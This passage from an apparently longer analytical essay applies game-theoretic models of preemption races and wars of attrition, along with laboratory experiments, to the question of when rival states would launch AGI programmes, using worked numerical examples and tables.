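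Market growth can also determine which equilibrium occurs. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* models two firms adding capacity and finds that joint investment is the only equilibrium when demand is very volatile or when the market's average growth rate is close to the interest rate. These are the conditions that raise a single investor's trigger most. Under other conditions the firms invest at inefficient dates, but over a broad range of realistic values they still keep the gains from investing.

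Kuno Huisman and Peter Kort's 2004 model adds a better technology that may arrive later. A firm that adopts the current version could be stuck with it while its rival waits for the better one. If the better technology is likely enough to arrive, a preemption game can turn into one in which the second mover gets more than the first.

A choice between projects can split the preemption region. In *A duopoly preemption game with two alternative stochastic investment choices* (2019), two firms can each pick one of two investments. They race to be first in two separate ranges of demand and are more reluctant to lead outside them. Demand could therefore rise out of one range, and the firms would be less eager to lead until it reached the other.

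When firms can expand many times, the value of waiting also depends on the strategies they follow. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (2024) considers firms that watch each other's capacity and can preempt any expansion. If each expands whenever the price reaches one fixed level, the net gain from any investment falls to zero in equilibrium, as it would under perfect competition. This happens largely because, with a fixed price trigger, preempting a rival does not reduce the value of future growth, so a firm loses nothing by doing it. The same game also has equilibria in which the option to wait keeps a positive value, even though every firm can preempt every other.

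### Why an advantage today need not start a race

*Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (Steg, 2018) shows that a race need not begin as soon as the leader's payoff, L, exceeds the follower's, F, because a player that moves now also gives up whatever both sides could have gained by waiting.

In an invented example, two states can launch a programme today or in a year. Leading today is worth 45 and following is worth 30, with all values in today's terms. By next year they will have learned whether AGI brings large benefits that spread to everyone. There is an even chance that it does, and the leader and the follower will then each get 120. Otherwise the programme will be worthless and neither will launch. Waiting is therefore worth 60 to each state, more than leading today, so neither has to launch now, even though leading beats following by 15.

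Now suppose that in the good case the leader would get 200 and the follower 40. Both states would race for the 200, and the race would reduce each state's payoff to 40. Although the leader's average payoff next year is 100, waiting is worth only 20, half of 40, so the race starts today.

Steg's general result has the same logic. It applies to equilibria in which the two players always expect equal payoffs, and it assumes that moving together is never better than leading or following. In such an equilibrium, neither player can expect more than it would get by choosing the best time to collect the smaller of L and F. If L today is above that amount, preemption is inevitable.

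A race at one date can also make a race at an earlier date inevitable. Suppose the payoffs are certain and both states know them:

| Year | L | F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 30 |
| 1 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 |

The states race in year 0, even though both could get 60 by waiting until year 2. They would never reach year 2, because they would race in year 1, when leading is worth 100, and get 20 each. Without the year 2 payoff, the ceiling in year 0 is 30, which is less than the 45 from leading. Steg's procedure repeats this check until it has found every date at which a race is unavoidable. The states can hold back at all other dates if each expects the other to do so. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015) likewise identifies times at which firms cannot delay in equilibrium and conditions under which they can avoid racing.

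News about the future can therefore start a race even if today's payoffs haven't changed. In the first example, a report that almost all of AGI's benefits would go to the leader would be enough to make both states launch.

### What people did in the laboratory

Anderson, Friedman and Oprea tested how much people lower their triggers when they have rivals in *Preemption Games* (2010). According to a 2008 working paper by Anderson and colleagues, the subjects were 72 undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who earned an average of $19.56 each.

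Each subject watched a line on a screen that showed the value of an investment. The value started at 50 and moved up or down by 3 per cent every fifth of a second. At each step there was also a small chance that the opportunity would disappear. The subject had a private cost, drawn at random between 50 and 80 in each round, and could press the space bar to invest whenever the value was above that cost. A successful investor earned the difference between the value and the cost.

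Subjects first played 10 rounds alone, then 25 rounds in randomly matched groups of three, and then 10 more alone. In a group, the first to invest took the whole profit. Subjects learned when their rivals had invested only after the round was over, so they could not react during it.

Half of the subjects faced settings in which a lone investor should wait until the value reached 1.5 times the cost, and for the other half the best multiple was 1.8. In theory, this difference should almost vanish in groups, because the threat from rivals outweighs everything else. With two rivals, the predicted trigger for investing is at or just below (2 × cost + 80)/3.

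| | Lower option value | Higher option value |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted trigger alone, for a cost of 65 | 97.5 | 117 |
| Predicted trigger with two rivals, for a cost of 65 | at most 70 | at most 70 |
| Observed median alone, all costs | about 80 | about 87 |
| Observed median with two rivals, all costs | 66 to 67 | 66 to 67 |

The observed medians are adjusted for rounds that ended before a subject had invested. Competition sharply lowered the value at which people invested. Behaviour differed clearly between the two settings when subjects played alone, but not significantly when they played in groups. In groups, the investor with the lowest cost won about 80 per cent of the time and the one with the highest cost less than 5 per cent.

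The subjects' decisions were closer to the theory's predictions when they had rivals than when they played alone. Without rivals, most invested well before the predicted trigger, so they undervalued waiting even when nobody could preempt them. The measured effect of competition is therefore smaller than the theory predicts.

Theory also predicts that subjects with higher costs will accept smaller margins above cost. Many subjects seem instead to have added roughly the same margin whatever their cost. Simulations suggest that this rule lost them less than one cent a round. Their margins shrank over the 25 rounds they played in groups, so experience made them move sooner.

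The experiment shows that rivals can destroy most of the value of waiting when the first mover takes everything, which is the only kind of contest it covers. It does not test whether people would hold back together in a contest like Weeds's, where a late starter can still win. Nobody appears to have repeated it directly. In *The Strategies of New Technology Adoption under Real Options*, Teffahi and Hichri tested other models in the laboratory, including Huisman and Kort's duopoly, and also measured their subjects' risk aversion.

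## What happens when each side would rather follow than lead?

If each side also loses something by waiting, the contest is a war of attrition, a model Maynard Smith devised to explain how animals display at each other until one leaves. He looked for behaviour that was evolutionarily stable, meaning that a rare mutant could not do better by behaving differently. A fixed waiting time is not stable, because a mutant that waited slightly longer would win every contest. In a stable population, animals wait for unpredictable lengths of time.

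Bishop and Cannings studied a more general version in 1978, but only for identical players. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* extended the theory to players with different payoffs and to contests with any time limit.

### How long each side waits

Suppose two states each lose 4 for every year in which neither launches a programme, and that a state gets 20 more by following than by leading. L therefore falls by 4 a year, and F is always 20 above L. (The example ignores discounting.)

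If both states had fixed launch dates, the one with the earlier date would do better to launch immediately and avoid the cost of waiting. The alternative is for both to choose their dates at random. A state will do that only if it expects to do equally well by launching now or a little later, which determines how likely its rival must be to launch:

1. Waiting for a short time, dt, costs the state 4 × dt.
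2. If the rival's hazard rate is h, it launches during that time with probability h × dt, which is worth 20 to the state that waited.
3. The cost and the expected benefit are equal when h = 4/20 = 0.2.

In general, the rival's hazard rate at date t must be:

h(t) = −L′(t) / [F(t) − L(t)]

Here L and F are the waiting state's own payoffs, and L′ is the rate at which L changes. Each side therefore moves at a hazard rate equal to the rate at which its rival loses by waiting, divided by its rival's gain from following.

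Both rates are 0.2 per year in the example. Either state can launch first, so the combined rate is 0.4 and the first launch comes after 1/0.4 = 2.5 years on average. Half of such contests end within 1.7 years, but about 14 per cent last more than five years.

Each state loses 10 by waiting 2.5 years, and its even chance of being the follower is worth 10 on average. The loss from waiting therefore cancels the expected gain from following, and each state does no better than if it had launched at the start. In a race, players lose the advantage of leading in a similar way, but by moving too early.

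The formula implies, oddly, that the state that loses less by waiting is more likely to move first. Suppose a patient state loses 4 a year by waiting and an impatient one loses 6, perhaps because they disagree about when the payoff will arrive. To keep the impatient state willing to wait, the patient one must launch at a rate of 6/20 = 0.3. The impatient state launches at a rate of only 0.2, so the patient state moves first 60 per cent of the time.

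### Equilibria in which one side moves at once

The game also has equilibria in which one particular state launches immediately and the other never launches. A state that loses 4 a year would rather launch now than wait more than five years for a gain of 20, so it launches at once if it expects its rival to hold out longer than that. The rival keeps waiting because it always expects the launch in the next moment. Neither state loses anything by waiting, and the follower gets the full 20.

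Either state can be the one that launches, including the patient one. In intermediate equilibria, one state launches immediately with some probability, and otherwise both wait, each launching at the usual rate. If that probability is one half, the other state gains 10 on average and the state that may launch immediately gains nothing. Only one state can launch immediately with positive probability, because if both did, each would prefer to wait an instant to see whether the other had launched.

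Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson show that random waiting is most likely to be an equilibrium when the players are identical or the contest has no deadline. In one of their examples, an oil company loses its lease if it has not drilled by a deadline. Because drilling just before the deadline is better than losing the lease, there are no equilibria with random waiting. If waiting until the end is worth more to both players than leading at the start, both may wait.

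Random waiting can also fail when a war of attrition follows a period in which leading was better. When L falls below F, the gain from following is close to zero, so the required hazard rate (the waiting cost divided by that gain) would be infinite.

Unpredictable payoffs may matter too. In *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2019) find that players don't randomize how long they wait if payoffs fluctuate during the contest and each player would get a different amount by quitting. But *The War of Attrition under Uncertainty* describes an equilibrium in which two firms in this situation fight a war of attrition, so the question is not settled.

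### Why a small chance of a stubborn rival matters

The basic theory has so many equilibria that it cannot predict who will move first. One way to narrow them down is to suppose that each state has a small chance of being stubborn, meaning it will never launch first, however much it loses by waiting. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul developed this argument for bargaining, and David Myatt applied a similar one to wars of attrition between unequal players.

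If the patient and impatient states each have a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn, then the longer one waits, the more its rival suspects it of being stubborn, because an ordinary state would probably have launched by then. Once a state is sure that its rival is stubborn, it has no reason to keep waiting, so it launches. Both states must therefore become sure at the same time.

At a hazard rate of 0.3, the chance that the patient state is still waiting falls to 1 per cent after about 15 years. At a rate of 0.2, the impatient state's chance would take 23 years to fall that far. The two dates coincide only if the impatient state launches immediately with a probability of 78 per cent.

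| Chance that each state is stubborn | Chance that the impatient state launches at once |
|---|---|
| 1% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 95% |

As the chance of stubbornness approaches zero, the impatient state becomes almost certain to launch at once. Even a tiny chance of stubbornness therefore selects one equilibrium and reverses the odd prediction that the patient state usually gives in first.

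If the states lose the same amount each year and are equally likely to be stubborn, neither launches at once, and each waits for a random time, as before. But if both lose 4 a year and one has a 5 per cent chance of being stubborn while the other has a 1 per cent chance, the state with the 1 per cent chance launches immediately with a probability of 80 per cent. A slightly stronger reputation for stubbornness can therefore give a state a large advantage. These calculations assume that both sides know and agree on the probabilities, which is a demanding assumption for rival governments.

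### Where the follower's advantage comes from

A follower may be able to copy what the leader paid to develop. It can also learn from the leader's mistakes or find out whether the technology works at all, as in Hoppe's model. An oil company may let its neighbour drill first for the same reason. A follower may also do better because the technology keeps improving while it waits.

Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993) model this last source of advantage in *Better Late than Early*. Two firms have access to a new technology whose quality improves at a steady rate, and each can turn it into a product only once. The first to enter has the market to itself until the second enters, but the second sells the better product from then on.

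If L overtakes F before the leader's best date, the firms race. Otherwise, one firm enters at that date, and the other follows later with a better product and earns more. The leader still earns as much as it would if it could choose its date freely, because its rival doesn't want to enter first. Dutta and colleagues call this a maturation equilibrium. The firms race instead if the first entrant can lock in customers, if imitation is slow, or if buyers have similar tastes.

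In their worked example, the formulas imply that the follower earns more than the leader only if the keenest buyer values quality at least 30 times as much as the least keen. Even with the widest range of tastes that the example allows, the follower earns only about 3 per cent more. Dutta and colleagues also consider only plans without randomisation. Between the leader's best date and the date when L overtakes F, L is falling and both firms would rather follow, so a costly war of attrition could occur in that period too.

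When each rival would rather follow, the one whose best date for going first comes earlier may be able to make the other lead by letting that date pass. A firm already selling an older product has more to lose from replacing it, so its best date is later than a newcomer's. If the newcomer lets its own date pass, it shows that it intends to follow, and the established firm then has to lead. Similarly, a state that visibly passes up its best moment to launch may be signaling to its rival that it is prepared to wait.

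### How the cost of copying can start a race

In an invented example, a technology is worth 100 to each state that has it. The leader pays 60 to develop it and gains an extra 20 from being the only one with it until the follower's copy is ready. Leading today is therefore worth 60, and following is worth 100 minus the cost of copying. Each state loses 4 for every year of delay.

| Cost of copying | Gain from following | Average wait for the first launch | Average payoff to each state |
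|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 3.75 years | 60 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.5 years | 60 |
| 30 | 10 | 1.25 years | 60 |
| 36 | 4 | 6 months | 60 |
| 50 | −10 | none | 50 |

When copying costs less than 40, the states are in a war of attrition. Cheaper copying makes following more attractive, but neither state benefits on average because both wait longer, which cancels the gain.

Once copying costs more than 40, leading is better than following and the contest becomes a race. At a cost of 50, both states try to launch immediately. They have a one-in-three chance of launching together and getting only 40 each, which lowers the average payoff to 50. A state that made its secrets harder to copy could therefore start a race that left both sides worse off.

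A longer head start has the same effect. If copying still costs 20 but being the only state with the technology is worth 50 instead of 20, leading is worth 90 and following 80, so the states race. Whether AGI would be a race or a waiting contest therefore depends on how much it costs to copy a rival's AI and how long copying takes.

### When waiting is pleasant but being last is costly

In the reverse war of attrition that Stańczak and Struski proposed in September 2026, a player earns income while it waits but suffers a penalty if its rival moves first. Besides the shops with old stock, their examples include firms that put off servicing their machines. A firm that keeps its machine running while its rival's is shut down wins extra business, but the machine wears out faster and may break down.

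Each player wants to move as late as possible while still moving before its rival. Suppose both commit to a date. If the dates differ, the player with the earlier date could have waited a little longer and still been first. If the dates are the same, either player would do better to move slightly earlier and avoid the risk of the penalty. So no pair of fixed dates is an equilibrium.

In the only equilibrium that treats the players alike, neither moves for a while, and then each moves at a random date no later than a known date, T. The chance of moving at a given moment must balance the income from waiting against the risk of being caught out. In the simplest case, where the rival's move does not change the income from waiting, the probability of moving per year is the yearly income divided by the penalty for being caught out.

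To compare the two games, suppose that waiting earns 4 a year instead of costing 4, that being last costs 20 instead of gaining 20, and that T is year 10:

| | War of attrition | Reverse war of attrition |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest first move | At once | Year 5 |
| Average date of first move | Year 2.5 | Year 6.7 |
| Latest possible move | No limit | Year 10 |
| Hazard rate of each player | Constant at 0.2 | Rises from 0.2 in year 5, without limit |

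A larger reward for following delays the first move in a war of attrition, while a larger penalty for being last brings it forward in the reverse game. If the penalty rises from 20 to 30, for example, players may start moving in year 2.5 instead of year 5. A long quiet period is also weaker evidence of restraint in the reverse game, because the chance of a move is zero at first and then climbs steeply.

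If a rival's move raises the income from waiting, the quiet period lasts longer. In the example, doubling that income after the rival's move would postpone the earliest first move to about year 6.5.

The result depends on players sticking to their dates. Once the rival has moved, the penalty is already due and waiting may be more attractive than before, so a player that could freely revise its plan would often keep waiting. Stańczak and Struski argue that firms with booked repair crews or fixed promotion dates cannot easily change their plans. A government can usually postpone a launch, so the prediction fits governments less well. The paper is also purely theoretical.

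### What people did in the laboratory

Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008), in *Less fighting than expected*, ran 22 sessions with 282 subjects at the University of Mannheim. In the main version, two subjects competed for a prize worth 100 points while a clock ran on their screens. Each paid a cost every second, and the first to press a button lost. Subjects knew their own cost but only the range of their rival's, which in most sessions was 2.2 to 4.4 points a second. In theory, a player with a cost of 3.3 points a second should hold out for about 18 seconds, and one with a cost of 4 points for about 5 seconds.

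Subjects with higher costs gave up sooner, as the theory predicts. But with that range of costs, they held out about 18 per cent less time than predicted, and pairs spent about 21 per cent less. Practice did not bring them closer to the prediction. Meeting the same opponent six times in a row made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that they were quietly cooperating.

When subjects instead chose their longest waiting time in advance, the shortfall was only about 8 per cent and could have been due to chance. Watching the costs mount may therefore make people give in sooner, although Hörisch and Kirchkamp could not explain the difference. The prediction also assumes players do not mind risk. Hörisch and Kirchkamp calculate that players who dislike risk should give up earlier, so the subjects were not necessarily making mistakes.

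Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010), in *War of Attrition*, found a closer match with theory. Their 190 subjects each played 20 rounds as one of two firms in an overcrowded market. A firm received 100 points a second while it shared the market and 400 once it was alone, and paid a private cost for every second it stayed. A firm that left could not return. Each round had a 1 per cent chance of ending every second.

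In the second half of the sessions, the higher-cost firm left first in 76 per cent of pairs and the lower-cost firm in 18 per cent. In the rest, the round ended before either firm left. When the difference in costs was large, the higher-cost firm left first almost every time. The median gap between actual and predicted exit times was zero. Because the contest ended when one firm left, the experiment provides little evidence of how long low-cost firms would have stayed.

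The experiment also tested the effect of stubborn rivals, which were firms with costs below 100. These firms made money even while sharing the market, so they had no reason to leave. Costs ranged from 95 to 405 in half of the sessions, which made about 2 per cent of firms stubborn, and from 40 to 460 in the other half, which made about 14 per cent stubborn. As the theory predicts, contests ended sooner when stubborn rivals were more common. It made no significant difference whether Oprea and colleagues described the cost of staying as a loss or as a forgone gain.

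In both experiments, players did not know each other's costs. When everyone knows them, some models predict that one particular player will give in at once. Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman tested this in 2004 with groups of three, in which one player had to volunteer for the others to benefit. According to Oprea and colleagues, the player predicted to volunteer did so only 41 per cent of the time. So even if a state knows that its rival has more to lose by waiting, it cannot count on the rival to move first.

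## Who moves first when rivals expect the payoff at different dates?

When two states disagree about the date of the payoff, the one that expects it sooner should launch first. It should also launch later than it would against a rival that shared its view, because a rival that expects a distant payoff is less eager to launch first. We can see why by changing one number in the race for a prize in year 5.

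### A race in which only A expects the prize soon

Suppose State A still expects the prize in year 5, but State B expects it in year 10. Each knows the other's forecast but keeps its own. As before, the leader gets 120 and the follower 20, the interest rate is r = 5 per cent, and launch costs start at 150 and fall at a rate of g = 20 per cent a year.

Leading is worth 100 more than following on the day the prize arrives. For A, that difference is worth 77.9 today. For B, which expects to wait twice as long, it is worth only 60.7. B would therefore lead only once the present value of the launch cost had fallen to 60.7. If B expects the prize at date T(B), its preemption date is:

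t = [ln(150/100) + r × T(B)] / (r + g) = (0.405 + 0.5) / 0.25 ≈ 3.62

B prefers to follow until year 3.62, so A can wait for launch costs to fall without risking its lead. After that, B prefers to lead, and if A planned to wait until year 4, its preferred date, B would launch just before then. A therefore launches at year 3.62, when leading is worth 17.2 more to A than following.

If B expects the prize in year 15, B's preemption date is year 4.62. A then launches in year 4, as it would with no rival, and keeps a gain of 22.7. In general, A launches at B's preemption date or at its own preferred date, whichever comes first. A's own preemption date, year 2.62, no longer affects when it launches.

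| A expects | B expects | First launch (year) | Leader | Launch cost | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | Year 5 | 2.62 | Either | 77.9 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Year 5 | Year 10 | 3.62 | A | 60.7 | 32.8 | 12.1 |
| Year 5 | Year 15 | 4.00 | A | 55.2 | 38.3 | 9.4 |
| Year 10 | Year 10 | 3.62 | Either | 60.7 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Year 15 | Year 15 | 4.62 | Either | 47.2 | 9.4 | 9.4 |

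Each payoff is the state's own estimate, based on the date it expects.

The first launch comes on the same date whether two states both expect the payoff in year 10 or disagree about when it will arrive, so an observer could not use that date to tell the two cases apart. But the states that agree lose much more by racing. Without a rival, either would wait until year 9 and get 57.0, instead of the 12.1 it gets from racing.

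Each extra year in B's expectation delays B's preemption date by r/(r + g) years, which is 0.2 years here, or about ten weeks. The delay is short because a year's wait reduces the value of the prize by only about 5 per cent, and launch costs fall by that much in ten weeks. Other rates give different results:

| Interest rate | Yearly fall in launch costs | Delay per year of disagreement | First launch if B agrees on year 5 | First launch if B expects year 10 | A's gain from leading if B expects year 10 |
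|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 0.09 years | 2.30 | 2.75 | 8.6 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.20 years | 2.62 | 3.62 | 17.2 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.11 years | 1.46 | 2.01 | 17.2 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.33 years | 3.02 | 4.00 | 15.5 |

Disagreement matters little to governments that barely discount the future. If launch costs fall faster, the first launch comes sooner, but A's gain stays at 17.2 because A still launches when the cost has fallen to 60.7. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, B's preemption date is after year 4, so A can wait for its preferred date.

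At the original rates, A launches in year 4 if B expects the prize after about year 11.9. Beyond that point, a larger disagreement doesn't change A's launch date, which is the same whether B expects the prize in year 12 or year 50.

A state that thinks AGI is far off may also doubt that it will ever come, and that doubt postpones its move more than the expected delay does. If B expected the prize in year 5 but thought there was an even chance that it would never arrive, its preemption date would be year 5.4, later than if B were certain that the prize would come in year 15.

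Waiting for B also limits what A loses if B is right. When B expects the prize in year 10, A launches in year 3.62, and both states get 12.1 if B is right. But when B expects the prize in year 15, A launches in year 4, before B thinks leading is worthwhile. If the prize does arrive in year 15, A gets 1.5 and B gets 9.4.

### What A has to know about B

A can keep its gain only if it judges B correctly. Suppose A wrongly thinks that B also expects the prize in year 5. A launches in year 2.62, although B is not about to launch, and gets 15.6 instead of the 32.8 it could have had by waiting a year. Suppose instead that A makes the opposite mistake and thinks B expects year 15 when B expects year 10. A plans to launch in year 4, but B launches first, and A again gets 15.6, which is 17.2 less than it could have had by judging B correctly.

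B's beliefs about A matter less. If B assumed that A also expected the payoff in year 10, B would still be ready to launch from year 3.62, and A would still launch then.

But B could gain by misleading A. If B expected year 10 but convinced A that it expected year 15, it could launch just before year 4 and get 17.6 instead of 12.1. A rival that secretly expected year 5 would gain even more, getting 38.3 instead of 15.6. A therefore has good reason to doubt a rival that publicly dismisses AGI.

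A's decision to launch in year 3.62 also depends on a credible threat from B to launch soon afterward if A does not. *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* points out that several earlier models of unequal firms lack such a threat. In those models, the weaker firm plans to wait for the best date to follow, so the stronger firm could do better by delaying a little longer. For the race to start in year 3.62, A must also be certain of leading, and B must be certain that the two will not launch together.

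Once that date has passed, A's advantage disappears. Suppose a treaty prevents both states from launching until year 3.8 and then collapses. Both would now rather lead than follow. As in the race between equals, each must keep its rival indifferent between moving and hesitating. A has much more to gain from leading, so B must move in each quick round with a probability of 51 per cent. A needs to move with a probability of only 9 per cent. The outcomes are:

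- B leads with a probability of 84 per cent.
- A leads with a probability of 8 per cent.
- Both launch together with a probability of 8 per cent.

If the two states launch together, they share the prizes equally, as before. On average, A gets only 15.6. A would therefore gain nothing from launching at a lower cost in year 3.8. If an agreement delayed both states a little past year 3.62 and then failed, A would lose its whole advantage.

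### What models of unequal firms add

Expecting the prize later affects B's timing in the same way as a higher launch cost. At 5 per cent interest, a five-year difference is equivalent to a 28 per cent higher cost, and a ten-year difference to one 65 per cent higher. This conversion is useful because economists have studied rivals with unequal costs in detail, using models in which both firms make the same forecast of the market.

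*Real Options in an Asymmetric Duopoly* (Pawlina and Kort, 2004) models two competing firms that can each pay for an improvement. The firms' profits fluctuate at random, and one firm's investment reduces the other's profit. The firms differ only in what the improvement costs them, for instance because one can borrow more cheaply or already owns equipment that is easier to upgrade.

When the firms race, the low-cost firm invests at its rival's preemption point or its own preferred point, whichever comes first, as A does in the prize example. Any cost difference, however small, ensures that the low-cost firm leads, and leading earns it more than following would, so rents are not equalized. But a tiny difference brings only a tiny gain. If B expected the prize in year 5.1, A would be certain to lead but would gain only 0.4.

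The table applies the rule to the earlier market-entry example, in which a firm with no rival enters when the market is worth 200. One firm's entry cost is 100, and the other's varies. The second column gives the disagreement that would have the same effect at the example's interest rate of 4 per cent.

| Rival's entry cost | Equivalent disagreement | Value at which the rival would lead | Value at first entry | Leader's gain over following |
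|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 133 | 133 | 0 |
| 110 | 2.4 years | 152 | 152 | 11 |
| 120 | 4.6 years | 173 | 173 | 23 |
| 130 | 6.6 years | 198 | 198 | 36 |
| 140 | 8.4 years | 229 | 200 | 39 |

A 30 per cent cost disadvantage is almost enough to remove the rival's influence on the leader's timing. Pawlina and Kort also calculate the disadvantage at which the rival would never gain by leading, at any market value. The ratio of the two costs must be at least:

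κ* = [(w^b − 1) / (b(w − 1))]^(1/(b − 1))

Here b is the exponent from the single investor's problem, and w is the ratio of two differences in profit. The first is the profit of a firm that has invested alone minus the profit of the firm left behind. The second is what the firm left behind gains by investing too. In the market-entry example, b and w are both 2, so κ* is 1.5, and a rival with a cost of 150 or more would never want to lead. More uncertainty lowers κ*, so a smaller cost disadvantage is enough to remove the threat that the rival will invest first.

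The disadvantaged firm can even benefit from a rise in its own cost. The leader then faces a weaker threat and invests later, so the disadvantaged firm keeps its existing profit for longer. Similarly, a state known to expect AGI later might gain if its rival responded by launching later and the state valued the extra years of the status quo. In the prize example, B gains nothing this way because its payoff does not depend on when A launches.

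### When a difference ends mutual restraint

Disagreement about the payoff date delays a race that would have happened anyway, but it can also start a race between rivals that would otherwise have waited. Pawlina and Kort find that firms invest together at a late date only if their costs are similar enough and the advantage of moving first is small. A low-cost firm has more reason to invest first if its rival would take longer to follow, because it would be alone in the market for longer.

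The invented firms that could both wait until year 21.6 to buy a new machine show how this happens. Each expected 203 from waiting and at most 196 from leading. Now suppose the machine costs one firm 56 per cent more:

1. The high-cost firm would follow in year 12.8 instead of 10.6.
2. The low-cost firm would then have the new machine to itself for longer, which makes leading in year 9.2 slightly better than waiting for year 21.6.
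3. The high-cost firm can foresee this and would rather lead than be left behind, so the low-cost firm has to adopt earlier still, in about year 8.3.

The low-cost firm gets about 202, slightly less than it would have got by waiting, and the high-cost firm gets 185 instead of 202. Both lose because neither can trust the other to wait any longer.

In this example, restraint breaks down when the cost difference reaches about 55 per cent. At 5 per cent interest, a disagreement of about nine years over when the machine would start to affect profits would have the same effect. So if two states were holding each other back and one came to expect AGI much sooner than the other did, that state might launch even if it had never wanted to race an equal rival.

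Fear of bad news can also make the favoured firm, the one with lower costs, invest early. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* examines this in Pawlina and Kort's model. Both firms want to lead when demand is in a certain range. Above that range, the high-cost firm gains nothing by leading, because the low-cost firm would follow at once. The low-cost firm might then prefer to wait for demand to rise further, especially if investing would replace a profitable old product. But if demand fell back into the range, the firms would race and the low-cost firm would lose its advantage. It may therefore invest at much lower demand than it would without a rival.

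This happens only if demand can fall, which it can't in a steadily growing market with no uncertainty. For a state in the same position, a run of disappointing results that might shrink the expected prize would be a reason to launch sooner.

### A war of attrition between unequal states

If each state would rather follow, the basic theory gives the opposite answer about who moves first. Suppose A loses 6 from a year's delay and B loses only 2, because A thinks the payoff is close. Both value following 20 more than leading.

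When both states wait for random lengths of time, each one's hazard rate of launching depends on its rival's waiting cost, so A's is 2/20 = 0.1 a year and B's is 6/20 = 0.3. The first launch comes after 2.5 years on average, and B has a 0.3/0.4 = 75 per cent chance of making it, even though B's waiting cost is only a third of A's.

As with the patient and impatient states earlier, B has to launch often enough to keep A waiting, so more impatience in A only raises B's rate. If delay cost A 18 a year, B's rate would be 0.9 and B would move first 90 per cent of the time. The two plans fit together only if B launches at this rate, but that does not explain why B would choose to do so. B is indifferent between launching and waiting, so it gains nothing by launching at exactly that rate.

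The result also requires each state to know the other's waiting cost, and A becomes the first to move if either state gets it wrong:

- If A thinks that delay costs B 6 as well, A launches at a rate of 0.3. Waiting then brings B an expected gain of 6 a year at a cost of 2, so B never launches first.
- If B thinks that delay costs A only 2, B launches at a rate of 0.1. Waiting then brings A an expected gain of 2 a year at a cost of 6, so A launches immediately.

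If each state has a small chance of being stubborn, the impatient one, A, is likely to launch at once, as in the earlier war of attrition. The effect is stronger here because A loses three times as much as B by waiting.

| Chance that each state is stubborn | Chance that A launches at once |
|---|---|
| 10% | 78% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 99% |

Only a strong reputation for stubbornness could offset A's impatience. If A had a 10 per cent chance of being stubborn, B's chance would have to be 0.1 per cent for neither state to launch immediately.

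Waiting costs of 6 and 2 are also far apart for a disagreement about dates alone. Suppose a launch brings each state the same benefit, but A expects it sooner after the launch than B does. A's waiting cost is then three times B's only if A expects the benefit about 22 years earlier than B at 5 per cent interest, or 11 years earlier at 10 per cent. With a difference of five years at 5 per cent, A's waiting cost is only 28 per cent higher than B's, and B moves first 56 per cent of the time in the equilibrium with random waiting.

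These figures assume that both states gain the same amount from following, as they would if the gain came from saving development costs today. If the gain came entirely from a better version of AGI in the future, the state expecting a later date would discount both the gain and its waiting cost by the same proportion. The two states' hazard rates would then be equal, and the disagreement would not affect who moved first.

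### When each side has to guess what the other expects

The examples with open disagreement assume that A knows when B expects the payoff. If B's view is secret, the race changes because each state learns something from the other's failure to launch.

Hendricks distinguishes innovators, which can adopt first, from imitators, which can only copy. Innovators wait past the preemption date because an innovator that holds back may be mistaken for an imitator. From some later date, they adopt at random times, and each is certain to have adopted by its preferred date.

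The same reasoning applies to two states that both expect the prize in year 5, if each suspects that its rival expects the prize too late to want to lead before year 4. A rival with that expectation would behave like an imitator throughout the race.

| Chance that the rival expects a late prize | Earliest possible launch (year) | Expected gain over following |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.62 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.74 | 2.3 |
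| 50% | 3.25 | 11.3 |

Each state expects to keep a share of the 22.7 equal to the chance that its rival expects a late prize. If A knew that B expected the prize in year 15, A would keep all of it. A secret disagreement therefore softens the race less than an open one. But when two states in fact agree, secrecy gives them a gain they would not get if they knew they agreed.

Hendricks also considers a technology that may turn out to be worthless. If the advantage of moving first is small, innovators wait beyond the date best for both, each hoping the other will test the technology first. Doubt about the rival thus slows a race when moving first has a large advantage and prolongs a war of attrition when following is better.

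Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, study secret progress instead of secret types. Two firms privately improve an invention through advances that arrive at random, and the first to file for a patent ends the contest. Each firm files once its invention reaches a quality threshold, which the firm lowers over time.

The standard falls in this model because a rival that has gone longer without filing has had more time to make progress and may be close to filing. In Hendricks's model, by contrast, a long silence is reassuring because it suggests that the rival is an imitator. If a rival's laboratories had published nothing for a year, a state would need to know which explanation was more likely before deciding whether to hurry.

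Even so, secrecy lengthens the contest. If both firms could see each other's progress, each would try to file a little earlier than the other, until both were patenting minor inventions. When progress is secret, a firm does not know whether its rival is close to filing, so it is under less pressure to file early. Hopenhayn and Squintani also find that stronger patent rights can delay filing when research is costly compared with developing an invention, because a larger prize makes it more valuable to wait for a better result.

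*Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012) studies two competitors who each enter the contest at a random, secret time, so neither knows whether the other is present until one of them moves. Private information also tends to preserve some of the gain from waiting in this setting. Competitive pressure rises at some times and falls at others.

### How differing priors change the lesson from silence

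If both states started from the same prior, B's reluctance would be evidence about AGI, because B's scientists might have seen something discouraging. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* describes a 2021 model by Bobtcheff and colleagues in which this possibility creates a winner's curse. A firm about to invest first worries that its rival privately received bad news and quit, so it gathers more information before investing. Private information can therefore make a state more cautious when its rival holds back.

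If A and B disagree because their priors differ, B's reluctance reflects only how B interprets evidence that both have seen. A learns that B is less likely to race but has no reason to move back its own expected date, so it can treat B's caution as an opportunity. A quiet laboratory in B could therefore give A a reason either to doubt AGI or to take more time over its own launch, depending on why A thinks they disagree.

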